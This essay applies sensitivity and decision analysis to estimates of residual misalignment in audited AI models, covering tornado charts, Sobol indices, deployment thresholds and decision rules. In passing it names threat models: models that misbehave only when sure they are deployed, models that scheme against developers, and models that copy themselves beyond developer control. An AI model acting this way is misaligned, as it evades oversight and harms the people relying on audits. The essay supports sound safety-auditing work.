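Auditors can get more evidence from each trial by making misbehaviour more likely during testing. In Kaur's example, an adversarial testing campaign draws harmful behaviour from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. One clean campaign divides the odds of danger by nine. Getting the same reduction from ordinary prompts would take about 4,400 clean responses if dangerous models failed once in 1,000 prompts and acceptable ones once in 2,000. But the campaign's result is evidence about whether the model is dangerous, and no longer measures how often it would fail in ordinary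 use. The developer also has to measure the 90% rate on models already known to be dangerous, which brings all the difficulties of auditing games.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead estimate the probability that each test query produces a given behaviour. They found that the largest of these probabilities grow predictably with the number of queries, which let them forecast failures across up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. Such a forecast extrapolates from behaviour under test, so it would not reveal a model that misbehaves only when it is sure it has been deployed.

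## Showing which inputs matter with a tornado chart

In the invented example, the residual misalignment probability r runs from 0.01% to 25% when every stated uncertainty is included. Those two figures don't show whether the prior, the miss rate or the false-alarm rate makes the range so wide. *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes uncertainty analysis, which measures only how uncertain a prediction is, from sensitivity analysis, which can show which inputs make it uncertain.

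A tornado chart is one of the simplest forms of sensitivity analysis. It has a horizontal bar for each input, and the bar's length shows how much the result changes when only that input goes from its lowest to its highest value. The bars run from longest at the top to shortest at the bottom, which gives the chart its funnel shape.

The tornado chart comes from decision analysis, which turns a business or policy choice into a calculation and examines what the result depends on. *Spiderplots versus Tornado Diagrams for Sensitivity Analysis* compares it with the spiderplot, which is common among engineering economists and has a line for each input instead of a bar. A tornado chart can summarise many inputs, while a spiderplot gives more detail about a few.

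O'Reilly's *Figuring Out What Is Important*, from a handbook for managers, recommends the tornado chart especially to groups who disagree about the inputs. The group can stop discussing a disputed input if it is near the bottom of the chart, but has to work through the disagreement if it is near the top.

### Building the chart

The analyst starts by calculating r with every input at its central value, which gives a baseline of 0.97%. The next step is to move one input to its lowest value and recalculate r, then do the same with its highest value. That input goes back to its central value before the analyst moves another. For the miss rate, m, the prior odds stay at 0.03093 and the false-alarm rate at 0.05:

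m = 0.1: 0.03093 × 0.1/0.95 = 0.00326, so r = 0.32%

m = 0.7: 0.03093 × 0.7/0.95 = 0.0228, so r = 2.2%

Doing this for all three inputs and sorting them by length gives the chart.

| Input in the invented example | Range of the input | r at its lowest value | r at its highest value | Length of bar, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior, p | 0.001 to 0.30 | 0.03% | 11.9% | 11.9 |
| Miss rate, m | 0.1 to 0.7 | 0.32% | 2.2% | 1.9 |
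| False-alarm rate, f | 0 to 0.10 | 0.92% | 1.02% | 0.1 |

If the developer's advisers accept the range for the false-alarm rate, they can stop arguing about its exact value. Fixing it at 5% would lower the top of the full range for r only from 25% to 24%. According to *The future of sensitivity analysis*, one use of the method is to find inputs that analysts can safely fix at a single value.

But if the developer's only evidence about false alarms is that two sound models both passed, the false-alarm rate f could be as high as 0.84. If the range for f went up to 0.84, its bar would extend to 5.5% and move above the miss rate's bar.

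### What the length of a bar measures

A bar can be long because the result responds strongly to the input or because the input has a wide range. To separate the two, the analyst can change every input by the same factor. Halving the prior gives an r of 0.48%, and doubling it gives 1.98%. For the miss rate, the corresponding values are 0.49% and 1.92%. The effects are nearly equal because r, when small, is roughly m × p/(1 − f). On a spiderplot with percentage changes along the bottom, the lines for the two inputs would almost coincide near the baseline.

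The prior is at the top of the chart because its highest value is 300 times its lowest, compared with seven times for the miss rate. Bayes' rule does not give it more weight. A developer who narrowed the prior's range to 1.5% to 6% would shorten its bar to 1.5 points and move the miss rate to the top, without learning anything new about the model or the audit. A tornado chart is therefore hard to interpret unless it shows each input's range and the report explains where the ranges came from.

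The ranking also depends on how the analyst divides the inputs. Suppose the analyst calculates the prior by multiplying the probability that training gives the model unintended goals by the probability that such goals are severe. The first probability might be 0.02, 0.1 or 0.5, and the second 0.05, 0.3 or 0.6. Multiplying the two lowest values gives a prior of 0.1%, the two central values 3%, and the two highest values 30%, which are the same priors as before.

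But the chart now has two shorter bars in place of the prior's. The bar for unintended goals runs from 0.19% to 5.3%, and the bar for severity runs from 0.16% to 1.98%. The miss rate moves into second place, and 11.9% no longer appears on the chart. Splitting an input can be useful if different people know about different parts of it, but the analyst should also include a bar that shows the effect of moving the parts together.

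### When inputs change together

The longest bar in the original chart ends at 11.9%, less than half the joint worst case of 25%, because each bar keeps the other inputs at their central values. A two-way table varies two inputs at once. The one below keeps f at 5%.

| Prior in the invented example | r if m = 0.1 | r if m = 0.3 | r if m = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.07% |
| 3% | 0.32% | 0.97% | 2.2% |
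| 30% | 4.3% | 11.9% | 24.0% |

The tornado chart uses only the middle row and the middle column. Changing the miss rate moves r by only 0.06 percentage points in the top row, but by 19.7 points in the bottom row, which is more than the length of the prior's bar. An analyst who used 30% as the central prior would therefore find the miss rate at the top of the chart. So an adviser with a high prior has good reason to care about the audit's quality, even though the original chart makes it look minor.

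Statisticians have complained about one-at-a-time analysis for decades. Saltelli and Annoni (2010), in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*, call it the most popular practice in the literature and offer a geometric proof of its inefficiency. If all the combinations of three inputs are drawn as a cube with the baseline at its centre, moving one input at a time never leaves the largest sphere that fits inside the cube. That sphere fills 52% of the cube and leaves out the corners, where all three inputs are at their extremes. With ten inputs, the equivalent sphere fills only 0.25% of the space.

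In their later review, Saltelli and colleagues found that 42% of the highly cited papers they examined failed to explore the space of inputs properly. *An annotated timeline of sensitivity analysis* (Tarantola, Ferretti and colleagues, 2024) reports that such local methods still dominate in practically all disciplines. It warns that inputs can interact so that the best decision changes only when several of them change together.

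The invented example is too simple for this to cause much trouble. Raising one of its three inputs never lowers r, so the joint extremes are easy to find. A fourth bar from 0.01% to 25%, labelled "all inputs together", would correct the main false impression. In a larger model, raising an input might increase the risk in some cases and reduce it in others. The analyst then has to search many combinations of input values, usually by drawing them at random.

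### Linear and log-odds axes

The same chart looks different on a log-odds axis, where equal distances mean equal multiplications of the odds.

| Invented example | Length in percentage points | Length in powers of ten of the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 11.9 | 2.63 |
| Miss rate | 1.9 | 0.85 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Sum of the three bars | 13.9 | 3.52 |
| Range with all inputs together | 25.0 | 3.52 |

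On the linear axis, the prior's bar is about six times as long as the miss rate's, and the three bars add up to little more than half the full range. On the log-odds axis, the prior's bar is about three times as long as the miss rate's, and the three bars add up to the full range, apart from rounding. Their lengths stay the same whichever baseline the analyst chooses, because the inputs' effects under Bayes' rule add in log-odds. The interaction in the two-way table comes from measuring r in percentage points.

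The choice of axis also changes where the baseline falls within a bar. On the linear axis, 92% of the prior's bar lies above the baseline, so the chart seems to show that r could be much higher than 0.97%. On the log-odds axis, 57% of the same bar lies below the baseline, so r seems at least as likely to be much lower.

The linear axis suits questions about expected harm, as percentage points did for the range. The log-odds axis is better for finding the source of a disagreement or substituting a different prior. On either axis, printing r as a percentage at both ends of each bar prevents most misreadings.

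### Variance-based indices and the distributions they need

Global sensitivity analysis varies all the inputs at once over their whole ranges. Its best-known measures are the indices that the Russian mathematician Ilya Sobol' introduced in 1993. An input's first-order Sobol index is the share of the result's variance that an analyst would expect to remove by learning that input exactly:

S = 1 − (average variance left after learning the input) / (total variance)

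Suppose the three priors in the two-way table are equally likely, and so are the three miss rates. Learning the prior would then remove 62% of the variance in r across the nine results, and learning the miss rate would remove 15%. The remaining 23% comes from the interaction between the two, which the tornado chart leaves out. If r is expressed in log odds, there is no interaction, and the shares are 91% for the prior and 9% for the miss rate.

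Calling the priors "equally likely" adds an assumption that was not in the set of priors. The interval from 0.1% to 30% doesn't specify which priors are more plausible, but a Sobol index requires a weight for each. If the analyst gives 98% of the weight to the 3% prior and 1% to each endpoint, the prior's index on the log-odds scale falls from 91% to 23%, and the miss rate becomes the more important input. Depending on how the weight is distributed within the interval, the prior's index can be anywhere from 0 to 94%. By contrast, the prior's 75% share of the width, calculated earlier, depends only on the endpoints.

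An analyst who has deliberately avoided choosing one prior should therefore be wary of publishing a single set of indices, because choosing the weights amounts to choosing a prior, only less visibly. Publishing indices for several weightings is more consistent. *Javelin Diagrams* proposes a tornado chart that also shows the probability that uncertainty about an input would change the decision. This chart has the same problem, because calculating that probability also requires a distribution.

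Inputs that depend on each other are a further problem. *The Token Efficiency Index* (2026), which scores how efficiently organisations use AI models, reports a first-order index of 0.69 for one input and a total index of 0.48. The total index adds interactions to the first-order effect, so it can't be smaller if the inputs are independent. The paper attributes the anomaly to a moderate correlation with another input and treats its indices as approximate. Advisers' priors and miss rates may well be correlated too.

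### Sensitivity results from AI risk models

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, calculates Sobol indices for a different question, whether AI progress could accelerate by itself with no growth in computing power or human staff. In the model, this requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. Efficiency is the amount of research AI does with a given amount of computing power, and capability is the share of research tasks it can do. Of 200,000 random draws of six inputs, 49% met both conditions.

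| What the analyst learns exactly | Share of the variance it removes |
|---|---|
| Rate of efficiency progress | 0.45 |
| Growth of research inputs | 0.11 |
| Any one of the other four inputs | 0.02 or less |
| All inputs except efficiency progress | 0.24 |

Efficiency progress has the largest index because its range is wide, which is much the same reason the prior has the longest bar. The efficiency condition depends on the ratio of efficiency progress to growth in research inputs, so changing either by the same factor matters equally for that condition. But Tadepalli's range for efficiency progress spans almost a factor of five, compared with less than two for research inputs. Existing estimates of efficiency progress also vary more than those of any other input.

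Together, the 0.45 and the 0.24 account for 69% of the variance, and the remaining 31% comes from efficiency progress interacting with the other inputs. Growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete, one of the inputs to capability, has an index that rounds to 0.00. This input may still matter to AI progress, but uncertainty about it seldom changed the outcome because the capability condition held in 85% of draws.

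Tadepalli warns that the 49% is not the probability of an acceleration, because the input distributions were chosen to span the published evidence. Similar caution applies to the indices, which depend on the same distributions. The finding that efficiency matters most is probably more reliable than the figure of 0.45, because efficiency's index is well above the others.

EleutherAI's *Dynamical models of AI governability* (2026) deals more directly with misalignment. It models the share of AI development work done by "uncooperative" AI, which tends to make its successors harder to oversee. With central inputs, the share settles at about 25%, above the 10% that the researchers treat as high risk. Halving the rate at which cooperative AI accidentally produces uncooperative AI would on its own bring the share below 10%, as would roughly tripling the monitoring effort or fixing known problems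 six times faster. Changing only the starting share would not, because the model always returns to the same long-run path.

When the researchers varied the uncertain inputs together, 35% of the sampled futures ended well, which the central result alone does not show. EleutherAI says the evidence for several of the most important inputs is weak, so both the 35% and the sizes of the required changes are rough estimates.

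Sometimes no input stands out. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates annual losses in nine attack scenarios from the number of attackers, their attempts, their chance of success and the damage per attack. The researchers used Borgonovo's delta, which measures how much the whole distribution of losses changes when one factor becomes known. They found that all four factors contributed similarly to the uncertainty in losses. Language models stood in for human experts in eight of the nine scenarios. The paper presents its results as illustrations rather than forecasts.

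### What nuclear and food-safety regulators ask for

Regulators in older fields expect more than a ranking of inputs. Navaie points out that nuclear regulators quantify residual risk with explicit uncertainty analysis rather than point estimates, and argues that alignment researchers should do the same. This is harder in alignment because part of the risk is adversarial.

The main American guidance is *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017). A PRA, or probabilistic risk assessment, calculates the chance of an accident from the chances of the failures that could lead to it. An earlier draft from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission divides uncertainty from lack of knowledge into parameter, model and completeness uncertainty.

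All the bars in the invented example show parameter uncertainty, which is doubt about the values of p, m and f. Model uncertainty is doubt about the calculation itself. For example, if the developer had run two central audits, r would be 0.31% with independent errors and 0.97% with errors that always coincided. The analyst could add a bar for that assumption.

Completeness uncertainty covers whatever the analysis leaves out, including phenomena nobody has recognised and known factors with no agreed method for handling them. A tornado chart can't show it as a bar, so the report has to describe it in words. AI developers can expect a lot of all three types of uncertainty. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) observes that experts on catastrophic AI risk dispute both the structure of the scenarios and the values of the key parameters.

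Companion guidance from the Electric Power Research Institute, an American research organisation, gives a framework for selecting, preparing, assessing and reporting sensitivity studies. It also covers "state-of-knowledge correlation", which arises when estimates of several inputs rely on the same information and so may all be wrong together. In an audit, the estimated miss rates of two tests would be correlated if both came from the same few planted models.

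The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) has similar expectations, and its scientific committee made uncertainty analysis "unconditional" for the agency's expert panels. *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* (Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues, 2018) defines this analysis as identifying the limitations in scientific knowledge and evaluating what they imply for the conclusions. According to EFSA's 2016 draft, assessors should begin at a level of detail that suits the case, use sensitivity analysis to direct further work to the uncertainties where it will help most, and report the methods and results of every step.

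A tornado chart can help direct further work, but it doesn't show the overall impact of the uncertainties on the conclusion. EFSA's *Reporting uncertainty analysis* says that an assessment must describe this impact in a form decision-makers can use, as well as identify the sources of uncertainty. In the invented example, that means publishing the joint range of 0.01% to 25% beside the chart.

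## Checking whether the range settles a deployment decision

For the invented developer, the residual misalignment probability r could be anywhere from 0.01% to 25%. Whether that range is narrow enough to settle the deployment decision depends on how bad it would be to deploy a misaligned model and how bad it would be to hold back a sound one.

### Deriving the threshold from the stakes

Suppose that, compared with holding the model back, deploying it gains G if the model is aligned and loses H if it is misaligned. Deploying is better on average when

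(1 − r) × G > r × H

The two sides are equal at the deployment threshold:

t = G / (G + H)

If deployment gains 1 when the model is aligned and loses 99 when it is not, the threshold t is 1/100, or 1%. The developer should deploy if r is below 1% and hold back if it is above. The threshold depends only on the ratio of loss to gain. A ratio of 9 to 1 gives a threshold of 10%, and a ratio of 999 to 1 gives 0.1%.

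Doctors have used this calculation since 1975, when Pauker and Kassirer asked how probable a disease must be before treating the patient is better than not treating. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives Pauker and Kassirer's answer as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who is ill and H is the net harm of treating someone who is not. In the deployment decision, misalignment corresponds to the disease and holding the model back corresponds to the treatment. Holding back a misaligned model has a net benefit of 99 and holding back an aligned one has a net harm of 1, so the threshold is again 1/(1 + 99).

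Engineers use a similar rule to decide whether to replace a structure that might fail. *Decision-theoretic reliability sensitivity* (Straub, Ehre and Papaioannou, 2021) gives an example in which replacement costs a hundredth as much as failure, so the engineers should replace the structure if its probability of failure is above 1%. The probability is 0.74%, so they should keep it.

The stakes have to match the event the prior refers to. Suppose a misaligned model has a 10% chance of causing a disaster that costs 1,000, and otherwise does its work and gains 1. If r is the probability of misalignment, the right loss to use is the misaligned model's average loss, 0.1 × 1,000 − 0.9 × 1, or about 99. Using 1,000 instead would lower the threshold to 0.1%, which is right only if r is the probability that the model would cause the disaster. An analyst who compared the probability of misalignment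 with 0.1% would ignore the 90% chance that a misaligned model does no damage. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn of a related mistake in medicine. When doctors define a disease by the outcome that treatment is meant to prevent, such as a new blood clot, they can count that outcome in both the probability and the stakes.

People can disagree about the stakes as much as about the prior. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* reports no consensus on how best to set the treatment threshold, which varies with the weight clinicians and patients give to risks and benefits. With AI, much of the loss could also fall on people who have no part in the decision. In *Acceptable Misalignment*, van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) argue that the remaining risk of harm from robots that keep learning after release is acceptable only if it is limited, justified and open to reassessment.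 They add that even a very closely aligned system might learn behaviour that society finds unacceptable. A developer that followed their standard would publish the gain and loss behind its threshold and revise them when circumstances changed.

### What the two-outcome model leaves out

The calculation assumes that the developer either deploys the model fully or not at all, and can't reverse the decision. In practice, the developer could release the model to a few users first. If this only reduces the possible gain and the possible loss by the same factor, the threshold stays the same. The threshold rises if the developer can detect misalignment during the early stage and withdraw the model. For example, if the developer would catch half of misaligned models after only a tenth of the harm, the average loss would fall from 99 to about 54, and the threshold would rise to 1.8%.

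Detecting harm later does not help if nobody can undo it, as when a model copies itself to computers outside the developer's control. Anthropic makes separate arguments for reversible and irreversible threats in its August 2026 report. A developer facing both kinds of threat would need to estimate how much of the loss it could still prevent after release.

The developer can also restrict what the model does. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) prove that trusting an AI with every type of decision requires near-perfect alignment. Trusting it with particular types can be rational even with significant misalignment, if its judgements are accurate enough or it can do things that people can't. But greater abilities also change which situations arise. For example, an AI that can run high-stakes negotiations may enter some that its owner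 would never have faced. Each proposed use therefore has its own gain, loss and threshold.

Holding a model back has risks too. Straub, Ehre and Papaioannou assume that a replaced structure has a negligible probability of failure, though they concede this is not quite true. A developer that holds a model back will probably keep using an older one or train another, which may also be misaligned. If the alternative were just as likely to be misaligned and could do as much damage, holding the model back would not reduce the risk.

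### Comparing the range with the threshold

The simplest test is whether the whole range for r lies on one side of t. If deploying gains 3 when the model is aligned and loses 7 when it is not, the threshold is 30%. The range of 0.01% to 25% is entirely below that, so deploying has positive expected value for every prior in the set and any audit quality within the stated bounds. With a threshold of 1%, the range doesn't settle the decision, because it extends from a hundredth of the threshold to 25 times the threshold.

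The developer can also apply the test without an exact threshold. An r of 25% means odds of one to three, so everyone in the example favours deploying if the loss is less than 3 times the gain. Everyone favours holding back if it is more than about 10,000 times the gain. Between those ratios, the answer depends on the prior and the audit's quality. Advisers don't need to agree on whether the loss is equal to the gain or twice as large, but for severe sabotage the loss is likely to be well over three times the gain.

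### The break-even prior

When the range includes the threshold, the analyst can work backwards from the threshold to the prior that would produce it. Dividing the threshold odds by L gives the odds of this break-even prior:

break-even odds = [t/(1 − t)] / L

At t = 1%, the threshold odds are 1/99, or 0.0101. For the weakest audit considered, L is 0.78 and the break-even odds are 0.0130, or a prior of 1.3%. For the strongest, L is 0.10 and the break-even prior is 9.2%.

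| Deployment threshold in the invented example | Break-even prior if L = 0.78 | If L = 0.316 | If L = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.13% | 0.32% | 0.99% |
| 1% | 1.3% | 3.1% | 9.2% |
| 10% | 12.5% | 26.0% | 52.6% |
| 30% | 35.5% | 57.6% | 81.1% |

With a threshold of 1%, readers whose prior is below 1.3% should favour deploying even if the audit was as weak as its bounds allow, and those whose prior is above 9.2% should favour holding back even if the audit was as strong as its bounds allow. Between those priors, the decision depends on how good the audit was, so readers need a better audit or better evidence about the quality of this one.

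The statistician I. J. Good published perhaps the first calculation of this kind in 1950, about extrasensory perception. *Reverse-Bayes methods for evidence assessment and research synthesis* (Held, Matthews and colleagues, 2021) describes his example. A person guesses a series of random digits and gets every one right. Each correct guess is ten times as likely if the person has the power as it is by chance, so 20 correct guesses multiply the odds by 10²⁰. Anyone who still thinks extrasensory perception is less likely than not must have started with odds below 1 in 10²⁰. After only three correct guesses, starting odds below 1 in 1,000 would be low enough. Believers and sceptics would never agree on a prior, but each side can use the calculation to see what prior it has to defend.

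The same method can expose an assumption that readers didn't know they were making. Many scientists think that a result that is just statistically significant at the 5% level has a 5% chance of being a false positive. Held and colleagues calculate that, for this to be true, the probability they assigned beforehand to there being no effect would have to be at most 10% to 28%, depending on how one converts the result into evidence.

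Some statisticians object that working backwards allows cheating, because people can choose whatever prior gives the conclusion they want. Held and colleagues reply that cheating is not inevitable, and that readers can check the resulting prior against what is already known. They consider the method useful when it is hard to agree on a prior but easy to specify the probability that would lead to a particular decision, which is the developer's situation. The developer can prevent cheating by fixing both its threshold and its priors before the audit.

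### Which inputs can change the decision

The analyst can work backwards to the other inputs as well. *Sensitivity Analysis for Threshold Decision Making with Dynamic Networks* (2012) describes a method for medical decisions that finds the upper and lower bounds within which an input can vary without changing the decision. In the invented example, r is 0.97% with central inputs, so deploying is only just the better choice at a threshold of 1%. If the analyst changes one input and leaves the others at their central values, deploying stops being better when

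- the prior rises above 3.1%,
- the miss rate rises above 31%, or
- the false-alarm rate rises above 8.1%.

All three limits lie within the inputs' stated ranges. Even the false-alarm rate can change the decision, although its bar on the tornado chart was only 0.1 percentage points long.

Straub, Betz and colleagues (2025) discuss the same problem in *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support*, using the example of choosing between three Swiss sites for storing nuclear waste. Some geological factors may greatly affect the probability that erosion exposes the waste within a million years, without changing which site is best. Others affect the probability less but are more likely to change the choice. Straub and colleagues recommend concentrating further research on the factors that could change the decision.

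But an input can change which decision is best without mattering much. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, r rises to 1.02%, and deploying has an average value of 1 − 100 × 0.0102, or −0.02. A developer that deployed anyway would lose only a fiftieth of what an aligned model would gain. If the prior were 30%, r would be 11.9% and the same decision would lose almost 11 times that gain. The analyst therefore needs to know how much a wrong decision would lose, as well as whether an input can cause one.

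### How strong the audit would have to be

To bring the whole range below 1%, the audit has to be strong enough for the highest prior. A prior of 30% has odds of 0.429, so the audit needs

L ≤ 0.0101/0.429 = 0.024

If the false-alarm rate is zero, that means a miss rate of at most 2.4%. Auditors in an auditing game would have to find all of about 155 planted models to bring the upper 95% bound on the miss rate that low.

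Several weaker audits could achieve the same reduction if their errors were independent. Four clean audits with the central L of 0.316 are enough, because 0.316⁴ is 0.010. Three are not enough, because they leave the top of the range at 1.3%. It would take two of the strongest audits considered, or 15 of the weakest, whose L is 0.778 before rounding.

But if the audits shared a weakness that let more than 2.4% of misaligned models pass them all, no number of clean results would bring the top of the range below 1%. The developer would need a different kind of evidence, a convincing reason to lower the highest prior, or a change in the stakes.

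### What holds for every prior

Some conclusions are the same for every reader in the set. For example, a clean audit multiplies anyone's prior odds by the same factor L, which is between 0.10 and 0.78.

Readers do have to accept the range for L, which may be contentious too. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review of Google DeepMind's argument that its models are not capable of scheming (secretly working against their developers). The reviewers assessed whether the tests supported that argument and recommended thinking in terms of likelihood ratios. But they gave no single estimates in their main text, because the judgements were highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. The main disputes were about whether the tests measured the right abilities and whether the results would carry over to deployment.

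The ranking of two models can also be the same for every prior strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose the developer trained two models the same way, so each reader has the same prior for both. Both pass the central audit, but only model A also passes a second, independent audit with an L below 1. Model A is then less likely to be misaligned for every such prior, even if nobody knows how good the first audit was. If the two models are equally useful and could do equal harm, the developer should prefer model A.

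This doesn't show that model A is safe enough to deploy. The ranking can also change if the models were trained differently. If the second audit has an L of 0.316, a reader whose prior odds of misalignment are more than 3.2 times as high for model A as for model B will still consider model B safer.

### The value of further evidence

More evidence is useful to a decision-maker only if it might change the decision. Decision analysts measure this usefulness as the value of information, the average improvement in the outcome from learning something before deciding. *Value of Information* (2017) distinguishes the value of learning the truth for certain (perfect information) from the value of collecting particular data (sample information). The value of perfect information is an upper limit on the value of any evidence.

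In the invented example, a developer that knew the truth would deploy only if the model were aligned, gaining 1 with probability 1 − r. Without more information, it would deploy if that had a positive average value, 1 − 100r, and otherwise hold back for a value of 0. The difference is

value of perfect information = (1 − r) − (the larger of 1 − 100r and 0)

A second audit is worth less because it makes mistakes. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* models an audit's contribution as the probability that it catches a fault the first reviewer missed. The table assumes that the second audit is free, is independent of the first, and has the central error rates. Values are in units of the gain from deploying an aligned model.

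| r after the first audit | Better choice at t = 1% | Value of perfect information | Value of a second central audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | Deploy | 0.01 | 0 |
| 0.97% | Deploy | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| 25% | Hold back | 0.75 | 0 |

If r is 0.97%, an alarm from the second audit would raise it to 12%, and the developer would hold the model back. The audit catches 70% of misaligned models, which reduces the expected loss by 0.7 × 0.0097 × 99, or 0.67. It also stops 5% of aligned models, which adds 0.05 to the expected loss, so the net reduction is 0.62.

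The second audit is worth nothing when r is 0.01% or 25%, because neither result would change the decision. At 0.01%, an alarm would raise r only to 0.14%, and the developer would still deploy. At 25%, a clean result would lower r only to 9.5%, and the developer would still hold the model back. Perfect information would still be worth 0.75 at 25%, because the model is probably aligned and holding it back gives up the gain from deployment. A developer at 25% should therefore look for much stronger evidence, with an L of about 0.03 or less, instead of repeating an ordinary audit.

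Both kinds of information are worth most when r equals the threshold. A free central audit can change the decision only if r is between 0.07% and 3.1%. If the audit cost a tenth of the gain from deploying an aligned model, it would be worth running only if r is between 0.22% and 2.8%. Doctors use a similar rule, which Pauker and colleagues described in 1980. According to *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease*, a disease can be too unlikely to justify a test, or likely enough for the doctor to start treatment without one, so testing is worthwhile only between those two levels.

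The invented developer's range for r extends past both ends of the interval in which a second audit would help. A reader who thinks r is 0.01% and one who thinks it is 25% would disagree about whether to deploy, but both would consider another ordinary audit pointless. Only readers whose estimates are closer to the threshold would commission one.

For the same reason, the developer can't give a single value for learning one of the inputs, such as the miss rate. That value is an average over the input's possible values, so it requires a probability distribution, as the Sobol indices do. Straub, Ehre and Papaioannou show that if the loss from an error is proportional to its square, the value of learning an input is proportional to its first-order Sobol index. The developer can avoid choosing a distribution by calculating the value of a proposed audit at several values of r, as in the table.

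### Does the range only restate the prior?

A critic could say that a range of 0.01% to 25% only restates the disagreement that existed before the audit. One way to test this is to compare the decisions the range settled before the clean result with those it settles afterward.

| Evidence in the invented example | Every prior favours deploying if the loss is | Every prior favours holding back if the loss is |
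|---|---|---|
| No audit | less than 2.3 times the gain | more than 999 times the gain |
| One clean audit, L from 0.10 to 0.78 | less than 3 times the gain | more than about 10,000 times the gain |
| Four independent clean audits, each with L = 0.316 | less than 235 times the gain | more than about 100,000 times the gain |

For a single audit, the critic is largely right. The audit settles the decision in favour of deploying only if the loss is between 2.3 and 3 times the gain. Even the 30% threshold does little to show the audit's value, because no prior in the set was above 30% before the audit. The clean result also creates new disagreement. If the loss were 2,000 times the gain, everyone would have held back before the audit, but afterwards readers with low priors who trust the audit would deploy.

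The objection fails when the evidence is stronger. After the four clean audits, r is at most 0.42%, so at a threshold of 1% every reader favours deploying. They agree about the decision even though the highest odds are still 428 times the lowest.

With a deployment threshold of 1%, even the single audit raises the prior below which a reader would deploy from 1% to somewhere between 1.3% and 9.2%. The adviser with a prior of 0.1% would deploy with or without the audit, and the one with a prior of 30% would hold back either way. The adviser with a prior of 3% would have held back before the audit, but should now deploy if L is below 0.33.

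## Deciding when the range crosses the threshold

A gain of 1 and a loss of 99 put the deployment threshold at 1%, which falls inside the hypothetical developer's range for r, 0.01% to 25%. The expected value of deploying, 1 − 100r, is +0.99 at the bottom of the range and −24 at the top, while holding back is always worth 0. If the developer had a single value for r, it would choose the option with the higher expected value, but with a range it needs a further rule, and the available rules lead to different choices.

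### Decision rules for a set of priors

*Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018), a survey first published in 2007, compares most of the well-known rules. The simplest is to choose the option whose lowest expected value is highest. Under this worst-case rule, holding back wins because its lowest expected value is 0, while deploying's is −24. Under a best-case rule, which compares the highest expected values instead, deploying wins with 0.99.

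The Hurwicz rule mixes the two. It gives the worst case a weight a and the best case the rest, so deploying is better if

−24a + 0.99(1 − a) > 0, or a < 0.99/24.99 = 0.04

A developer using this rule would therefore deploy only if it gave the worst case less than about 4% of the weight.

Minimax regret selects the option with the smallest maximum loss relative to the best choice for the same r. Deploying could be worse than holding back by up to 24, while holding back could be worse by at most 0.99, so the rule selects holding back. With only these two options, it gives the same choice as a Hurwicz rule with equal weights. It would allow deployment if the top of the range were below 1.99%, whereas the worst-case rule requires the top to be no higher than 1%.

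Other rules only discard options and may leave several. E-admissibility, which I. J. Good and Isaac Levi proposed, keeps every option that is best under at least one prior in the set. Maximality, Peter Walley's rule, discards an option only if some single alternative is better under every prior. Here both rules permit either choice.

| Rule | Choice in the invented example |
|---|---|
| Worst case | Hold back |
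| Minimax regret | Hold back |
| Hurwicz | Deploy if the weight on the worst case is below about 4% |
| Best case | Deploy |
| E-admissibility | Either |
| Maximality | Either |

Decision rules that agree when there are two options may disagree when a third is added. Suppose the developer could restrict the model's use, reducing the gain from 1 to 0.3 and the loss from 99 to 3. The worst-case rule would still favour holding back, because the restricted release is worth −0.53 if r is 25%. Minimax regret would favour the restricted release, which is never worse than the best option by more than 0.69.

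E-admissibility and maximality can also differ, though Troffaes shows that they always agree when there are only two options. Suppose the third option is a badly designed partial release that gains 0.3 or loses 35. Full deployment is better than this release if r is below 1%, and holding back is better if r is 1% or more. The partial release is therefore never the best option, so E-admissibility excludes it. Maximality permits it because neither alternative is better across the whole range. Yet the developer could do better at every r by deploying fully with a probability of 30% and otherwise holding back. Troffaes gives a similar example with a coin and counts it in favour of E-admissibility.

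Troffaes thinks the choice of rule depends on what the decision-maker wants, and doesn't name a single correct one. *Archimedean Choice Functions* (2020) observes that people often pick a rule because it is familiar, convenient or easy to compute. A developer that chose its rule after seeing the range could pick whichever gave the answer it wanted.

### Attitudes to ambiguity

Economists distinguish risk, where the probabilities are known, from ambiguity, where they are not. Daniel Ellsberg illustrated the difference in 1961 with a thought experiment about an urn in which a third of the balls are red and the rest are yellow or black in an unknown ratio. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, describes the usual intuitions that it is better to bet on drawing red than yellow, but better to bet on yellow or black than on red or black.

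No single probability for yellow fits both preferences, because the first implies that yellow is less likely than red and the second that it is more likely. The worst-case rule fits both. Red has a known chance of one third, while yellow's chance could be zero. "Yellow or black" has a known chance of two thirds, while the chance of "red or black" could be as low as one third. People with these preferences are averse to ambiguity.

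Deployment rules also reflect such attitudes. Two developers could agree about the priors, the audit and the stakes, publish the same range, and still make opposite decisions because one gives the worst case a weight of 3% and the other 10%. No further evidence about the model would show that either was wrong. A report that uses a range to reach a decision should therefore state the rule and the reasons for it, or readers will assume that the decision followed from the evidence alone.

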